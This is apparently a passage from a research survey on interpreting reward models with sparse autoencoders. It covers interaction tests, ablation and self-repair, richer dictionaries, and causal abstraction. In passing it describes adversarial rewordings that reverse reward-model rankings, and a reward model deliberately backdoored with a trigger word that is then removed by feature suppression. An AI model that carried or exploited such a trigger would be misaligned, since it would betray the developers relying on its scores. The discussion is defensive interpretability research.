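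When a model ranks some exceptions correctly and others wrongly, its activations may show why. If the web-address features are equally strong in both groups, the researcher can look for other features that differ between the groups and ablate them. Ablating a correcting feature should lower the score of a response with a useful address, but not the score of the same response without the address.

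The two groups must not differ in some irrelevant way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used GPT-4o to reword pairs from HH until a reward model reversed its ranking, then trained a classifier to tell these pairs from ordinary ones by their SAE features at layer 12. This classifier was 92 to 95 percent accurate, compared with 51 to 56 percent for one that used the activations themselves. But GPT-4o had reworded every reversed pair and none of the ordinary ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording. It would be better to compare reworded pairs whose ranking reversed with reworded pairs whose ranking didn't.

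### Why adversarial prompts need a separate count

A reward model may use crude rules only when text is unlike its training data, as Riggs thought had happened with the exchange of thanks. For example, a correction may depend on a sentence explaining what a link is for, which a short artificial prompt leaves out. If the model fails on such a prompt, its scoring is fragile, but it may still score ordinary responses well.

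Adversarial results also don't show how common a failure is. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly and kept only the edits that reversed the ranking, so the model's accuracy on the edited pairs was zero by construction. If researchers mixed such pairs with ordinary exceptions, the overall accuracy would depend mainly on how many of each they included.

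To estimate how often harmless edits matter, researchers have to choose the edits without looking at the scores. *DynaCF* (2026) describes two suitable measures: how much the score gap changes and whether the ranking reverses. It takes them after rewriting the chosen response to remove surface traits such as formatting or tone, while keeping the prompt and the rejected response fixed. It uses the absolute size of the change, but a test for compensation should keep the sign, because a correction and an uncorrected penalty move the score in opposite directions.

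### A two-by-two test

The interaction test for edited text, which compares the effect of an address with and without a request, can also be written as a contrast of four scores. Under the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3uc, it is

r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀ = 2 − (−1) − 1 + 1 = 3

The first subscript is 1 if the response contains an address, and the second is 1 if the user asked for one. If the effects of the address and the request were additive, the contrast would be 0.

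The wording of the prompts and responses adds noise, so the test needs many sets of four scores. If each score varies independently by about 1 point, the contrast varies by 2 points. With 100 sets, the standard error of the average is 0.2, which is small enough to detect a contrast of 3 easily but one of 0.4 only barely.

A positive contrast can also arise without a correction. Suppose the model adds up the points and then squeezes very low totals closer together. An address would then lower the score less in a response that already scored badly, whatever the user had asked. But squeezing cannot turn a penalty into a bonus, so if an address lowers the score without a request and raises it with one, the model must combine the address and the request in some other way.

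The researcher can also run this test by ablation. A requested address activates both the "address" and the "asked for" features, so the researcher scores it with both features intact, with only "address" ablated, with only "asked for" ablated, and with both ablated. Earlier attention layers may have copied the request from the prompt to the response, so the researcher should ablate "asked for" wherever it is active, including on the response.

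Running both versions helps locate the correction. Suppose the model has stored the product uc as v by the SAE's layer, so that r = 1 − 2u + 3v. Ablating u then raises the score from 2 to 4, ablating c leaves it at 2, and ablating both gives 4. The contrast is 2 − 2 − 4 + 4 = 0, even though the model corrects the penalty.

| How the model treats addresses | Contrast from editing text | Contrast from ablating u and c |
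|---|---|---|
| Corrects the penalty after the SAE's layer | 3 | 3 |
| Corrects the penalty before the SAE's layer | 3 | 0 |
| Penalises every address equally | 0 | 0 |

Repeating the ablations at several layers would show roughly where the contrast disappears. If the SAE has no feature for "asked for", only the text version is possible.

### How much SAE features interact

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions of this kind in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them and recorded the output, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a model that adds up each feature's separate effect and the other 128 to test it. The share of the variance that this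 additive model doesn't explain measures how much the features interact. They measured the interaction between two features with the same four-term contrast as the two-by-two test, averaged over which other features are present.

The web-address rule shows how large the measure would be for a strong correction. If u and c are each present half the time, the scores 2, −1, 1 and 1 are equally likely and have a variance of 1.19. The interaction contributes 3²/16 = 0.56 of this, so an additive model misses 47 percent. If 14 other features are also present half the time and each adds 1 point, the total variance rises to 4.69 and the share the additive model misses falls to 12 percent, although the correction is as strong as before. A small overall interaction therefore does not rule out an important one between two features.

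The additive model usually predicted outputs well. Its typical error was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it failed to explain about 2 percent of the variance. Across the 18 main combinations, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978, and adding terms for pairs raised it to 0.996. Interactions mattered much more when the researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its answers to exam questions. There the additive model failed to explain 64 percent of the variance, and the model with terms for pairs failed to explain 39 percent.

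One might suspect that SAEs make a network look additive when it isn't. To test how much depends on the choice of directions, Ma and colleagues replaced each set of SAE features with random directions that spanned the same space and added up to the same total. The SAE features interacted less in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the random directions left 12 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with the SAE's 2 percent. SAE training does not use the model's output, so nothing in it directly favours features whose effects on the output add up. This is some evidence that SAE features match units the model uses, at least on simple tasks such as copying and agreement. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a reward model, where a judgement may depend more on context. (*PolySAE* models interactions in the decoder, and so describes how features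 combine in an activation, not how they affect the output.)

There is some evidence of an interaction for hedging in reward models. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. They then calculated the difference between the average final activations of hedged and direct answers, removed that direction from the activations, and scored the answers again. Every model now preferred direct answers on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers where it couldn't.

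The opposite preferences are partly expected, because removing the average difference makes the average preference zero on the data used to calculate it. If the two groups of questions differ at all, one will probably have a positive preference and the other a negative one. But the method doesn't determine which group gets which sign, and in all five models the signs were the sensible way round. The models may therefore have contained a reasonable, context-dependent preference about hedging that a blanket penalty outweighed. Confirming this would require the original score changes for both groups.

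The same method did not work well for flattery or preferences for particular models' writing styles. Evidently, nonlinear computation can produce biases as well as correct them.

### Comparing attribution with ablation

Attribution at the last layer measures a component's direct contribution to the score, while ablation and patching also include its effects through later layers. If later layers cancel part of a penalty, the penalty's direct effect should be larger than its total effect. A mismatch between attribution and the other two methods could therefore be a sign of compensation.

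The rank correlations that Nadaf found between components' contributions and their patching effects varied widely from pair to pair:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

With only one pair per category, the averages are weak evidence about either model in general. Nadaf's explanation, redundancy, may partly explain the mismatch between attribution and patching, but the method could produce the same mismatch without it. Attribution counted only what a component added at the last token, while patching replaced its output at every token. Replacing the first MLP's output at every token changes most of what later layers receive, so a large effect is unsurprising. Also, if a component adds many points to one response and about as many to the other, swapping its output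 between them would change almost nothing. This might explain the mismatch for the last MLP, which redundancy cannot. Because the rankings used absolute sizes, they could not show whether any component worked against another.

Nadaf also added directions for six concepts to the activations, at strengths from −2 to 2, and measured the score. In the Skywork model, the score changed almost linearly with strength. The "agreement" direction, for example, raised it by 1.002 points per unit of strength. At first sight, this suggests that no nonlinear computation interferes with these concepts.

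However, each slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and w. Adding the directions just before the output, where a straight line is guaranteed, would give roughly the same slopes. It is also unclear what the directions represent, since adding "confidence" and adding "hedging" both raised the score. The straight lines are therefore weak evidence against a correction in earlier layers.

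Attribution can get the direction of an effect wrong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the changes implied by a linear probe with the measured effects of ablating single features in four language models. The implied and measured effects had opposite signs in 11 to 24 percent of cases. In many others, the probe implied no change because the feature was inactive at the last token, although ablating it elsewhere affected the output. A reward model also computes its score from the last token, so attribution at that token could miss a feature that acts on the address itself.

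### When the rest of the network makes up for an ablation

Ablation can also mislead by making an important component look unimportant, because other components may compensate for its removal. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, although the repair was incomplete and varied from head to head.

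In a reward model, self-repair could hide either a heuristic or its correction. Suppose two web-address features can each subtract 2 points, but the second acts only when the first is missing. Ablating the first leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher may conclude that the model doesn't penalise addresses. Ablating both raises the score by 2. Researchers may miss a correction in the same way if a second one replaces it. They should therefore ablate related features together as well as one at a time.

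It is tempting to picture the network noticing the damage and responding to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed:

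contribution = constant + γλ

A component with a negative γ opposes the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the component appears to compensate for the loss. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ fairly well. The proportion of opposing components may be unusual because the researchers picked components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for "true" and "false".

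Opposition proportional to a signal still gives a straight line, which is another reason not to infer too much from Nadaf's lines. Such opposition also isn't necessarily a correction, because a component that always cancels a third of the penalty reduces it for every address, whether or not the address is useful.

To find out whether later layers treat useful addresses differently, a researcher can ablate the "web address" feature twice, once with the later layers running normally and once with their outputs frozen at their original values. The first run gives the total effect and the second the direct effect. In this example, the direct penalty is 3 points:

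| | Change in score, later layers running | Change in score, later layers frozen | Points that later layers had added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| User did not ask for the address | +2 | +3 | 1 |
| User asked for the address | −1 | +3 | 4 |

Later layers add back 1 point for any address and 3 more if the user asked for it. Only the 3 extra points are a correction, and they equal the contrast in the two-by-two test.

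Ahmad and colleagues also offer a way to shortlist the components responsible. The more closely a later component's input weights matched the direction the original neuron wrote to, the larger its slope tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For a reward model, one could look for neurons whose input weights match the "web address" direction. The match doesn't show whether a component strengthens or opposes the penalty, so each candidate still has to be tested by intervening on it.

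How replaceable a feature seems can also depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the model's score for the token significantly more than removing comparable features did. But with Llama Scope SAEs, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 71 percent for most of the others. The researchers measured these ranks at the layer where they removed the feature, so the rest of the activation must have carried the information, and later layers could not have restored it.

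Even on Gemma 3 1B alone, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one kind of SAE and in 18 of 25 with another. A "://" feature could seem essential to a reward model's penalty with one SAE and replaceable with another. *SteerRM* took its SAEs from Llama Scope, so a weak ablation effect with those SAEs would be poor evidence that a reward model ignores the feature.

### Suppressing features and changing the training labels

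If a heuristic and its correction work together, removing only the heuristic should damage ordinary judgements. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides a partial test. The researchers reversed rankings in HH by adding a warning and reassurance, then tried two remedies. The first suppressed the SAE features that had become most overactive. The second left the model unchanged and added a learned weighted sum of all the SAE features to its score. Before either remedy, accuracy was 100 percent on the ordinary pairs and zero on the reversed ones.

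| Reward model | Suppression: ordinary pairs | Suppression: reversed pairs | Learned sum: ordinary pairs | Learned sum: reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 25.2% | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 60.5% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 91.4% | 39.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 82.5% | 50.4% | 95.6% | 92.0% |

Suppression did damage ordinary judgements, and it cut the Qwen model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 57.9. The suppressed features may therefore have done something useful, as expected if they worked together with a correction. But the method also discarded the SAE's reconstruction error, and it could push features below zero instead of setting them to zero. Either could cause general damage. Running the model on the reconstruction with no features suppressed would show how much of the loss came from discarding the error.

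The learned sum is in effect a correction that the researchers built themselves. Its success shows that the SAE features at layer 12 contained enough information to offset the added phrases, but the model's later layers had not offset them. The sum worked less well on rankings that GPT-4o had reversed by rewording, recovering only 21 to 65 percent of those in HH.

The fourth model is a useful check on the method because someone deliberately trained it to reverse its preferences when the prompt contained a trigger word, so we know the crude rule is real. Suppression recovered 95 percent of the pairs reversed by the trigger and kept 96 percent of the ordinary ones correct. The method can therefore remove a simple rule cleanly when there is one. It did much worse on the added phrases, so the models' responses to those phrases probably involve more than a few dedicated features.

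*SAFER* used features to change a reward model's training data instead of its activations. The researchers scored about 102,000 preference pairs by how strongly 32 safety features favoured the chosen response, then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new models. In a 1-billion-parameter model, reversing 0.5 percent of the labels (about 500 pairs) cut the safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Reversing the same number of random labels had no such effect. Reversing 5 percent cut the safety score to 71.8, but the score for ordinary chat stayed at about 91. When the researchers selected pairs by the reward model's own scores instead, the chat score fell to 57.5.

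The features clearly identified training pairs that matter for safety. But each result comes from a newly trained model, so it does not show how the original model used those features.

A developer could test for compensation more directly by training two reward models, one on all the data and one with the pairs in which annotators chose a useful address replaced by the same number of other pairs. If the contrast in the two-by-two test fell from 3 in the first model to about 0 in the second, the first model must have learned its correction from those exceptions. If it stayed near 3, the correction probably came from something broader, such as a general preference for responses that give users what they asked for.

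## Refitting with dictionaries that allow longer spans, curves and interactions

If an SAE's assumptions make a reward model look cruder than it is, an autoencoder with different assumptions should find richer features in the same activations. Researchers have tried analysing longer stretches of text, looking for curves, modelling interactions between features, and computing feature strengths more carefully. They tested these methods on language models and artificial data, not reward models, so the results show what kinds of structure an ordinary SAE can miss but don't establish what it has missed in any particular reward model.

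### Features of passages instead of tokens

An ordinary SAE decomposes the activation at each token separately, and much of what it finds concerns the word at that position. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead averaged the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them:

μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE encodes one chunk's average and predicts that of the next chunk in the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately. Neighbouring chunks usually share a subject but not exact wording, so features for particular words are less useful for this task.

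Averaging over a chunk of tokens can make a weak but persistent judgement look stronger than a strong but brief cue. Suppose that in a chunk of 100 tokens, a "web address" direction has strength 5 on one token and a "relevant to the request" direction has strength 0.5 on every token. On that one token, the web address direction is ten times as strong, but its average over the chunk is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for relevance. A chunk-level SAE could therefore miss a real penalty for web addresses, so it can supplement a token-level SAE but not replace it.

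Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on activations from one layer of the language model Qwen3.5-9B, using the same billion tokens, and sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary. For each feature, another language model read ten passages that strongly activated it. The feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. The share of features that passed was 34.8 percent for the Mean-Chunk SAE and 17.2 percent for the token-level BatchTopK SAE. Features with no clear pattern also failed, so not all the failures were surface features.

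The researchers also tested whether features could detect reasoning without its usual cue words. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose one feature per SAE and set how strongly it had to activate to count as a detection. A language model then rewrote held-out passages to remove either the cues or the reasoning while keeping the other. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages without cues, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent.

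The language model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking that the chosen token-level features missed. The artefact explanation predicts this result, which also fits the earlier failure of Ma, Liang and colleagues to find any token-level feature that qualified as reasoning.

However, the test favoured the chunk-level SAEs. The rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features and added such words to passages that contained no reasoning. It did not do the same for the words that activated the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that users will want to find reasoning that lacks obvious cue words. That is reasonable, but a fairer comparison would remove each SAE's own cues.

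The results are also more modest on their combined measure, which averages the share of cue-free passages detected with the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A feature that never responds therefore scores 50 percent. The BatchTopK SAE scored 46.6 percent, and three versions of an SAE trained on both chunk-level tasks scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent.

A researcher could test a chunk-level feature on a reward model by subtracting the feature's strength times its direction from the activation at every token in the chunk. This removes exactly the feature's contribution from the chunk's average activation. The test is useful because averaging can combine information from many tokens that the reward model never combines itself. If removing a "relevant to the request" feature leaves the score of a useful address unchanged, the feature describes the text but probably doesn't help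 correct the penalty.

### Curves that an SAE breaks into pieces

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found the circles on which language models arrange the days of the week by grouping SAE features with similar directions. If the days are evenly spaced and Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates

(cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7))

No single direction separates all seven days and keeps them in a natural order. Along the direction that points to Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

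*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes three ways in which an SAE can reproduce such a shape:

- **Capture.** The same small group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths together give the position.
- **Shattering.** Different features cover different regions, such as one feature for each day.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping features are active, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

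A sparsity penalty can push an SAE towards shattering a curve into separate features. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. An SAE with seven features, one for each day, can reproduce every day exactly with a single feature at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. An SAE with four features, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can also reproduce every day exactly, but it usually needs two active features, and the penalty averages 1.27λ.

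Suppose a curve lies in a flat k-dimensional space spanned by k of the dictionary's features. A theorem shows that accurate reconstruction then implies capture if every pair of features in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3. But the theorem assumes an ideal method of choosing feature strengths, and a single pair of near-duplicate features in the dictionary violates the similarity condition.

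In practice, SAEs did not capture curves compactly. The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On average, the reconstruction of a concept such as colour or temperature kept improving as they added features, even when there were already far more features than dimensions the concept occupied. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these last-digit features might label it "years ending in 7" and not realise that the model places years along a curve.

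If an SAE has shattered a curve, a researcher can sometimes recover the reward model's preference by putting the pieces in order. Take the half-circle for response length, with the score equal to sin θ, and suppose that five features cover it at equal intervals:

| Feature most active on | Angle | Points per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Very short responses | 0° | 0 |
| Short responses | 45° | 0.71 |
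| Medium responses | 90° | 1 |
| Long responses | 135° | 0.71 |
| Very long responses | 180° | 0 |

In order, the three bonuses show a single preference for medium-length responses.

This requires knowing which features belong together. Similar directions are not a reliable guide, because features that capture a curve may be perpendicular and features for distant parts of it may point in quite different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead groups features by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern of active features is proportional to

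exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over features of hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j after controlling for all the others. A positive J means the two tend to be active together, as in capture, while a strongly negative J means they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Dilution mixes positive and negative links, which makes the groups harder to find.

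The researchers tested several ways of grouping features on a set of nine, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is both separated the three concepts clearly, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. Nine features is a small test, and the researchers describe grouping features afterwards as a workaround. But when they ran the method without labels, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a scale they had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

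Such a scale could change how we interpret Riggs's "I don't know" feature. If the feature belongs to a group that represents degrees of uncertainty, a researcher could move the activation along the whole scale and record the score. A steady fall would suggest the reward model penalises all hedging, while a fall only at the far end would suggest it penalises refusals to answer. The researchers did something similar in Llama, moving activations from the centre of one cluster to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The output changed smoothly, so the curve affects the model's behaviour.

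### Adding products of features

*PolySAE* keeps the usual encoder but adds products of two and three features to the decoder:

x̂ = c + Af + λ₂B(f ⊗ f) + λ₃Γ(f ⊗ f ⊗ f)

The list f ⊗ f contains every product of two feature strengths, fᵢfⱼ, and f ⊗ f ⊗ f contains every product of three. A is the ordinary dictionary. Each column of B is a direction for a pair of features, and each column of Γ is a direction for a triple. Training sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

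With 16,384 features, there are about 268 million products of two strengths, so learning a separate direction for each would be impractical. PolySAE instead compresses f into a short list of sums, typically 64 for these products, and squares each one. The square of f₁ + f₂, for example, is f₁² + 2f₁f₂ + f₂², which contains the product of the two strengths. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3 percent to the SAE's parameters.

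In one passage about pouring espresso over beer, a "star" feature and a "coffee, tea" feature were both active on the word "Starbucks", and their product added a direction for the company. The ordinary SAE represented the word with a feature for companies such as Apple and Google, which is a reasonable description but omits the connection to coffee.

In a reward model, the product of the features "web address" and "the user asked for an address" could similarly have its own direction. A researcher could subtract only that product from the activation and rerun the later layers. If the product corrects the scores of requested addresses, removing it should lower those scores and leave the scores of unrequested addresses unchanged. This test could find a correction that the model has computed by the SAE's layer, but not one that a later layer computes.

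*PolySAE* reports an average improvement of about 8 points in F1 score for classifiers that use one feature to recognise properties such as a text's topic, sentiment or programming language. The tests covered four language models and three types of SAE. Each figure in the table is an average over the three types, and the last column adds the paper's reported gain from using five features to the one-feature scores.

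| Language model | Ordinary SAE, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | PolySAE's lead | Lead with five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

On Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models, PolySAE's lead almost disappeared with five features, so it is unclear how much PolySAE would help with a reward model of 8 billion parameters. Reconstruction error was about the same for both kinds of SAE, so PolySAE organised the information differently without preserving noticeably more of it.

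The classifier used only the feature strengths, not the products, so its improvement suggests that individual features become cleaner when the decoder can represent combinations separately. The improvement does not show that the language model computes or uses those combinations.

The direct evidence about the products is mixed. The strength of an interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so PolySAE had not simply learned which concepts often appear together. But random interactions would also have a correlation near zero. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of the strongest pairs on whether the combination had the meaning expected from its parts, and 12 percent scored above 0.9. Scoring randomly matched features the same way would show how many of these could be due to chance.

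*PolySAE* also presents a steering experiment as evidence that the interactions affect a model's output, but the experiment doesn't test them. When the researchers steered GPT-2 with a "Canada" feature and an "oil" feature, for example, it completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". They added only the ordinary directions of the two features, not the direction for their product, so the result supports only the quality of PolySAE's individual features.

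The bilinear autoencoder is the closest of the related methods that *PolySAE* names. It multiplies coordinates of the activation instead of features. A quantity such as x² + y² is constant around a circle centred on the origin, so one bilinear feature could in principle respond to a whole curve that an ordinary SAE splits across several features. Other researchers build multiplication into the network itself, so that they can read interactions from its weights. SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from SAE features, partly follows this approach, but like any new network it may score responses differently from a developer's existing reward model.

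### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

An SAE's encoder computes every feature strength in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder must recover some sparse combinations of features incorrectly, even when the activation contains enough information to recover them all. The result applies when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once.

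A small example shows why. Suppose that a two-dimensional activation stores three features in directions 120° apart:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If at most two features are active, each activation corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths. The encoder computes a's strength as ReLU(e₁x + e₂y + constant). It should return 1 for a alone, for a + b and for a + c, which are the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). These points do not lie on a line, so the expression inside the ReLU can equal 1 at all three only if it equals 1 everywhere. The encoder would then also return 1 for a's strength when only b is present.

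Iterative sparse coding avoids this by solving a new problem for each activation. It starts with every strength at zero and repeatedly corrects the strengths according to what the reconstruction still lacks:

new f = ReLU(f + step size × (Dᵀ(x − Df) − λ))

D is the dictionary, and Dᵀ(x − Df) measures how well each feature's direction matches the remaining error. For the activation a + b, with a step size of 1 and a negligible penalty, the strengths of a and b are 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. They approach the correct value of 1, while the strength of c stays at 0.

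Whether concepts can be recovered also depends on the number of dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses classical results on recovering sparse signals to estimate that an iterative method needs about 920 dimensions when 100 of a million concepts are active. Linear decoding needs about 20,000, according to the bound that Garg and colleagues derived. Many reward models have about 4,000, which is enough for the iterative method but not for linear decoding.

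A better encoder would help only if the dictionary's directions were right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. The training data left out certain combinations of features. For example, it might include feature 2 with feature 1 or feature 3, but never features 1 and 3 together. An SAE can then confuse feature 1 with feature 2, because they usually appear together. Similarly, if most web addresses in the training data for a reward model's SAE came with unreliable answers, a "web address" feature might partly represent unreliability.

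Iterative sparse coding handled new combinations almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. Replacing an SAE's encoder with this method while keeping the SAE's dictionary made no meaningful difference, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The SAEs' encoders were also imperfect, but the dictionary was the main problem.

Learning the dictionary by an iterative method helped on small problems. With up to 500 features, it gave an accuracy of 0.92 in classifying new combinations, compared with 0.83 when using the activations directly. But with 5,000 features, which is still far fewer than real dictionaries have, this method also learned poor directions, whose cosine similarity to the true ones was only about 0.25.

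The improvements on real language models were small. The table gives the average accuracy of text classifiers trained on each representation.

| What the classifier used | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE feature strengths | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Iterative sparse coding with its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

These tests did not hold back any combinations of concepts, so they say little about rare exceptions such as useful web addresses.

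O'Neill and colleagues found a larger difference in how easy features are to label. They trained three methods on GPT-2, then had GPT-4o label 500 features from each and use the labels to predict activations. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and an iterative method, but 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. The researchers suspect they trained the iterative method poorly. The higher score for the SAE with the extra layer counts against the common worry that a more powerful encoder would produce features people cannot understand.

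Someone who has found crude features in a reward model can easily check them by running a better encoder on the same dictionary. If no correction appears, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the dictionary may not contain the right direction. Learning a new dictionary takes more work but is more likely to reveal something the first one missed.

### When a method can find anything

More flexible methods can also find structure that the model does not use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

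Suppose a researcher proposes that a reward model first computes whether the user asked for a web address, then uses the result to correct its penalty. The researcher fits an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activation so that certain coordinates hold this yes-or-no value. To test the map, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, applies the inverse map and runs the rest of the model. The map's accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches what the proposed algorithm predicts.

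Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm fits every network that gives the same outputs if the map can be any invertible function. They mainly assume that each input produces a different activation and that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, which means the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network. The map can identify the two inputs from their activations and move the result to a point that produces the required output.

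Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one test, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. With a nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. With a linear map, it came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

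The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss an algorithm the network uses, while a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map will find the algorithm whether or not the network uses it. If a flexible map seemed to find a correction for useful web addresses, a reward model that penalised every address might have passed the same test.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can mislead, using grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A map can combine a direction that records a property of the input with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Suppose that one coordinate of a reward model's activation is 1 if the user asked for an address and −1 otherwise, but nothing later in the model uses it. Increasing a second coordinate raises the score. The activation is (1, 0) with a request and (−1, 0) without one. A map might select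 the diagonal direction (1, 1). Copying the value along this diagonal from the first activation to the second changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The score rises, so the request appears to affect it, although it normally has no effect.

The methods earlier in this section are less prone to this problem than alignment maps. Chunk-level SAEs, PolySAE and the Ising model learn from activations without using the model's output, so their training doesn't directly reward linking a request to a higher score. They can still fit patterns in the activations that don't affect the score, and a researcher who selects features by their effect on the score reintroduces some of the risk.

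It is sensible to try moderately flexible methods before maps that can bend the activation into any shape. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a value that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly and uses to produce its output. It counts circular features as linear but multidimensional, because a circle lies in a flat plane. Sutter and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of nonlinear storage, so part of the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Under either definition, a linear map to a plane is enough to study a circle.

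### Checking a richer explanation

The most informative control is a model that should not have the computation. A researcher can fit the same method to a reward model with random weights, just as frozen random dictionaries provide a control for feature labels. A better control is a trained reward model that is known to penalise every address, perhaps because its developer removed the pairs in which annotators chose a useful address. If the method finds a correction equally well in that model, finding one in the original model is not evidence that the correction exists.

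The researcher should also test interventions on material that differs from the data used to fit the method. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps did well on new sentences that reused familiar names, but poorly on sentences with entirely new names. For web addresses, the test prompts should include new sites, new topics and new ways of asking for a link. Randomly holding back a tenth of the prompts would not be enough if the same addresses also appeared in the prompts used for fitting.

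Finally, a more complicated explanation should be preferred only if it improves accuracy enough to justify the extra complexity. One way to test this is to count the bits needed to describe both the map and its mistakes. Over 1,000 swaps, recording which ones a map gets wrong takes about 469 bits if it is 90 percent accurate and 286 bits if it is 95 percent accurate. The improvement is therefore worthwhile only if the more complicated map takes fewer than 183 extra bits to describe, or about six 32-bit numbers. Practical versions of this method use more efficient descriptions, but the principle is the same.

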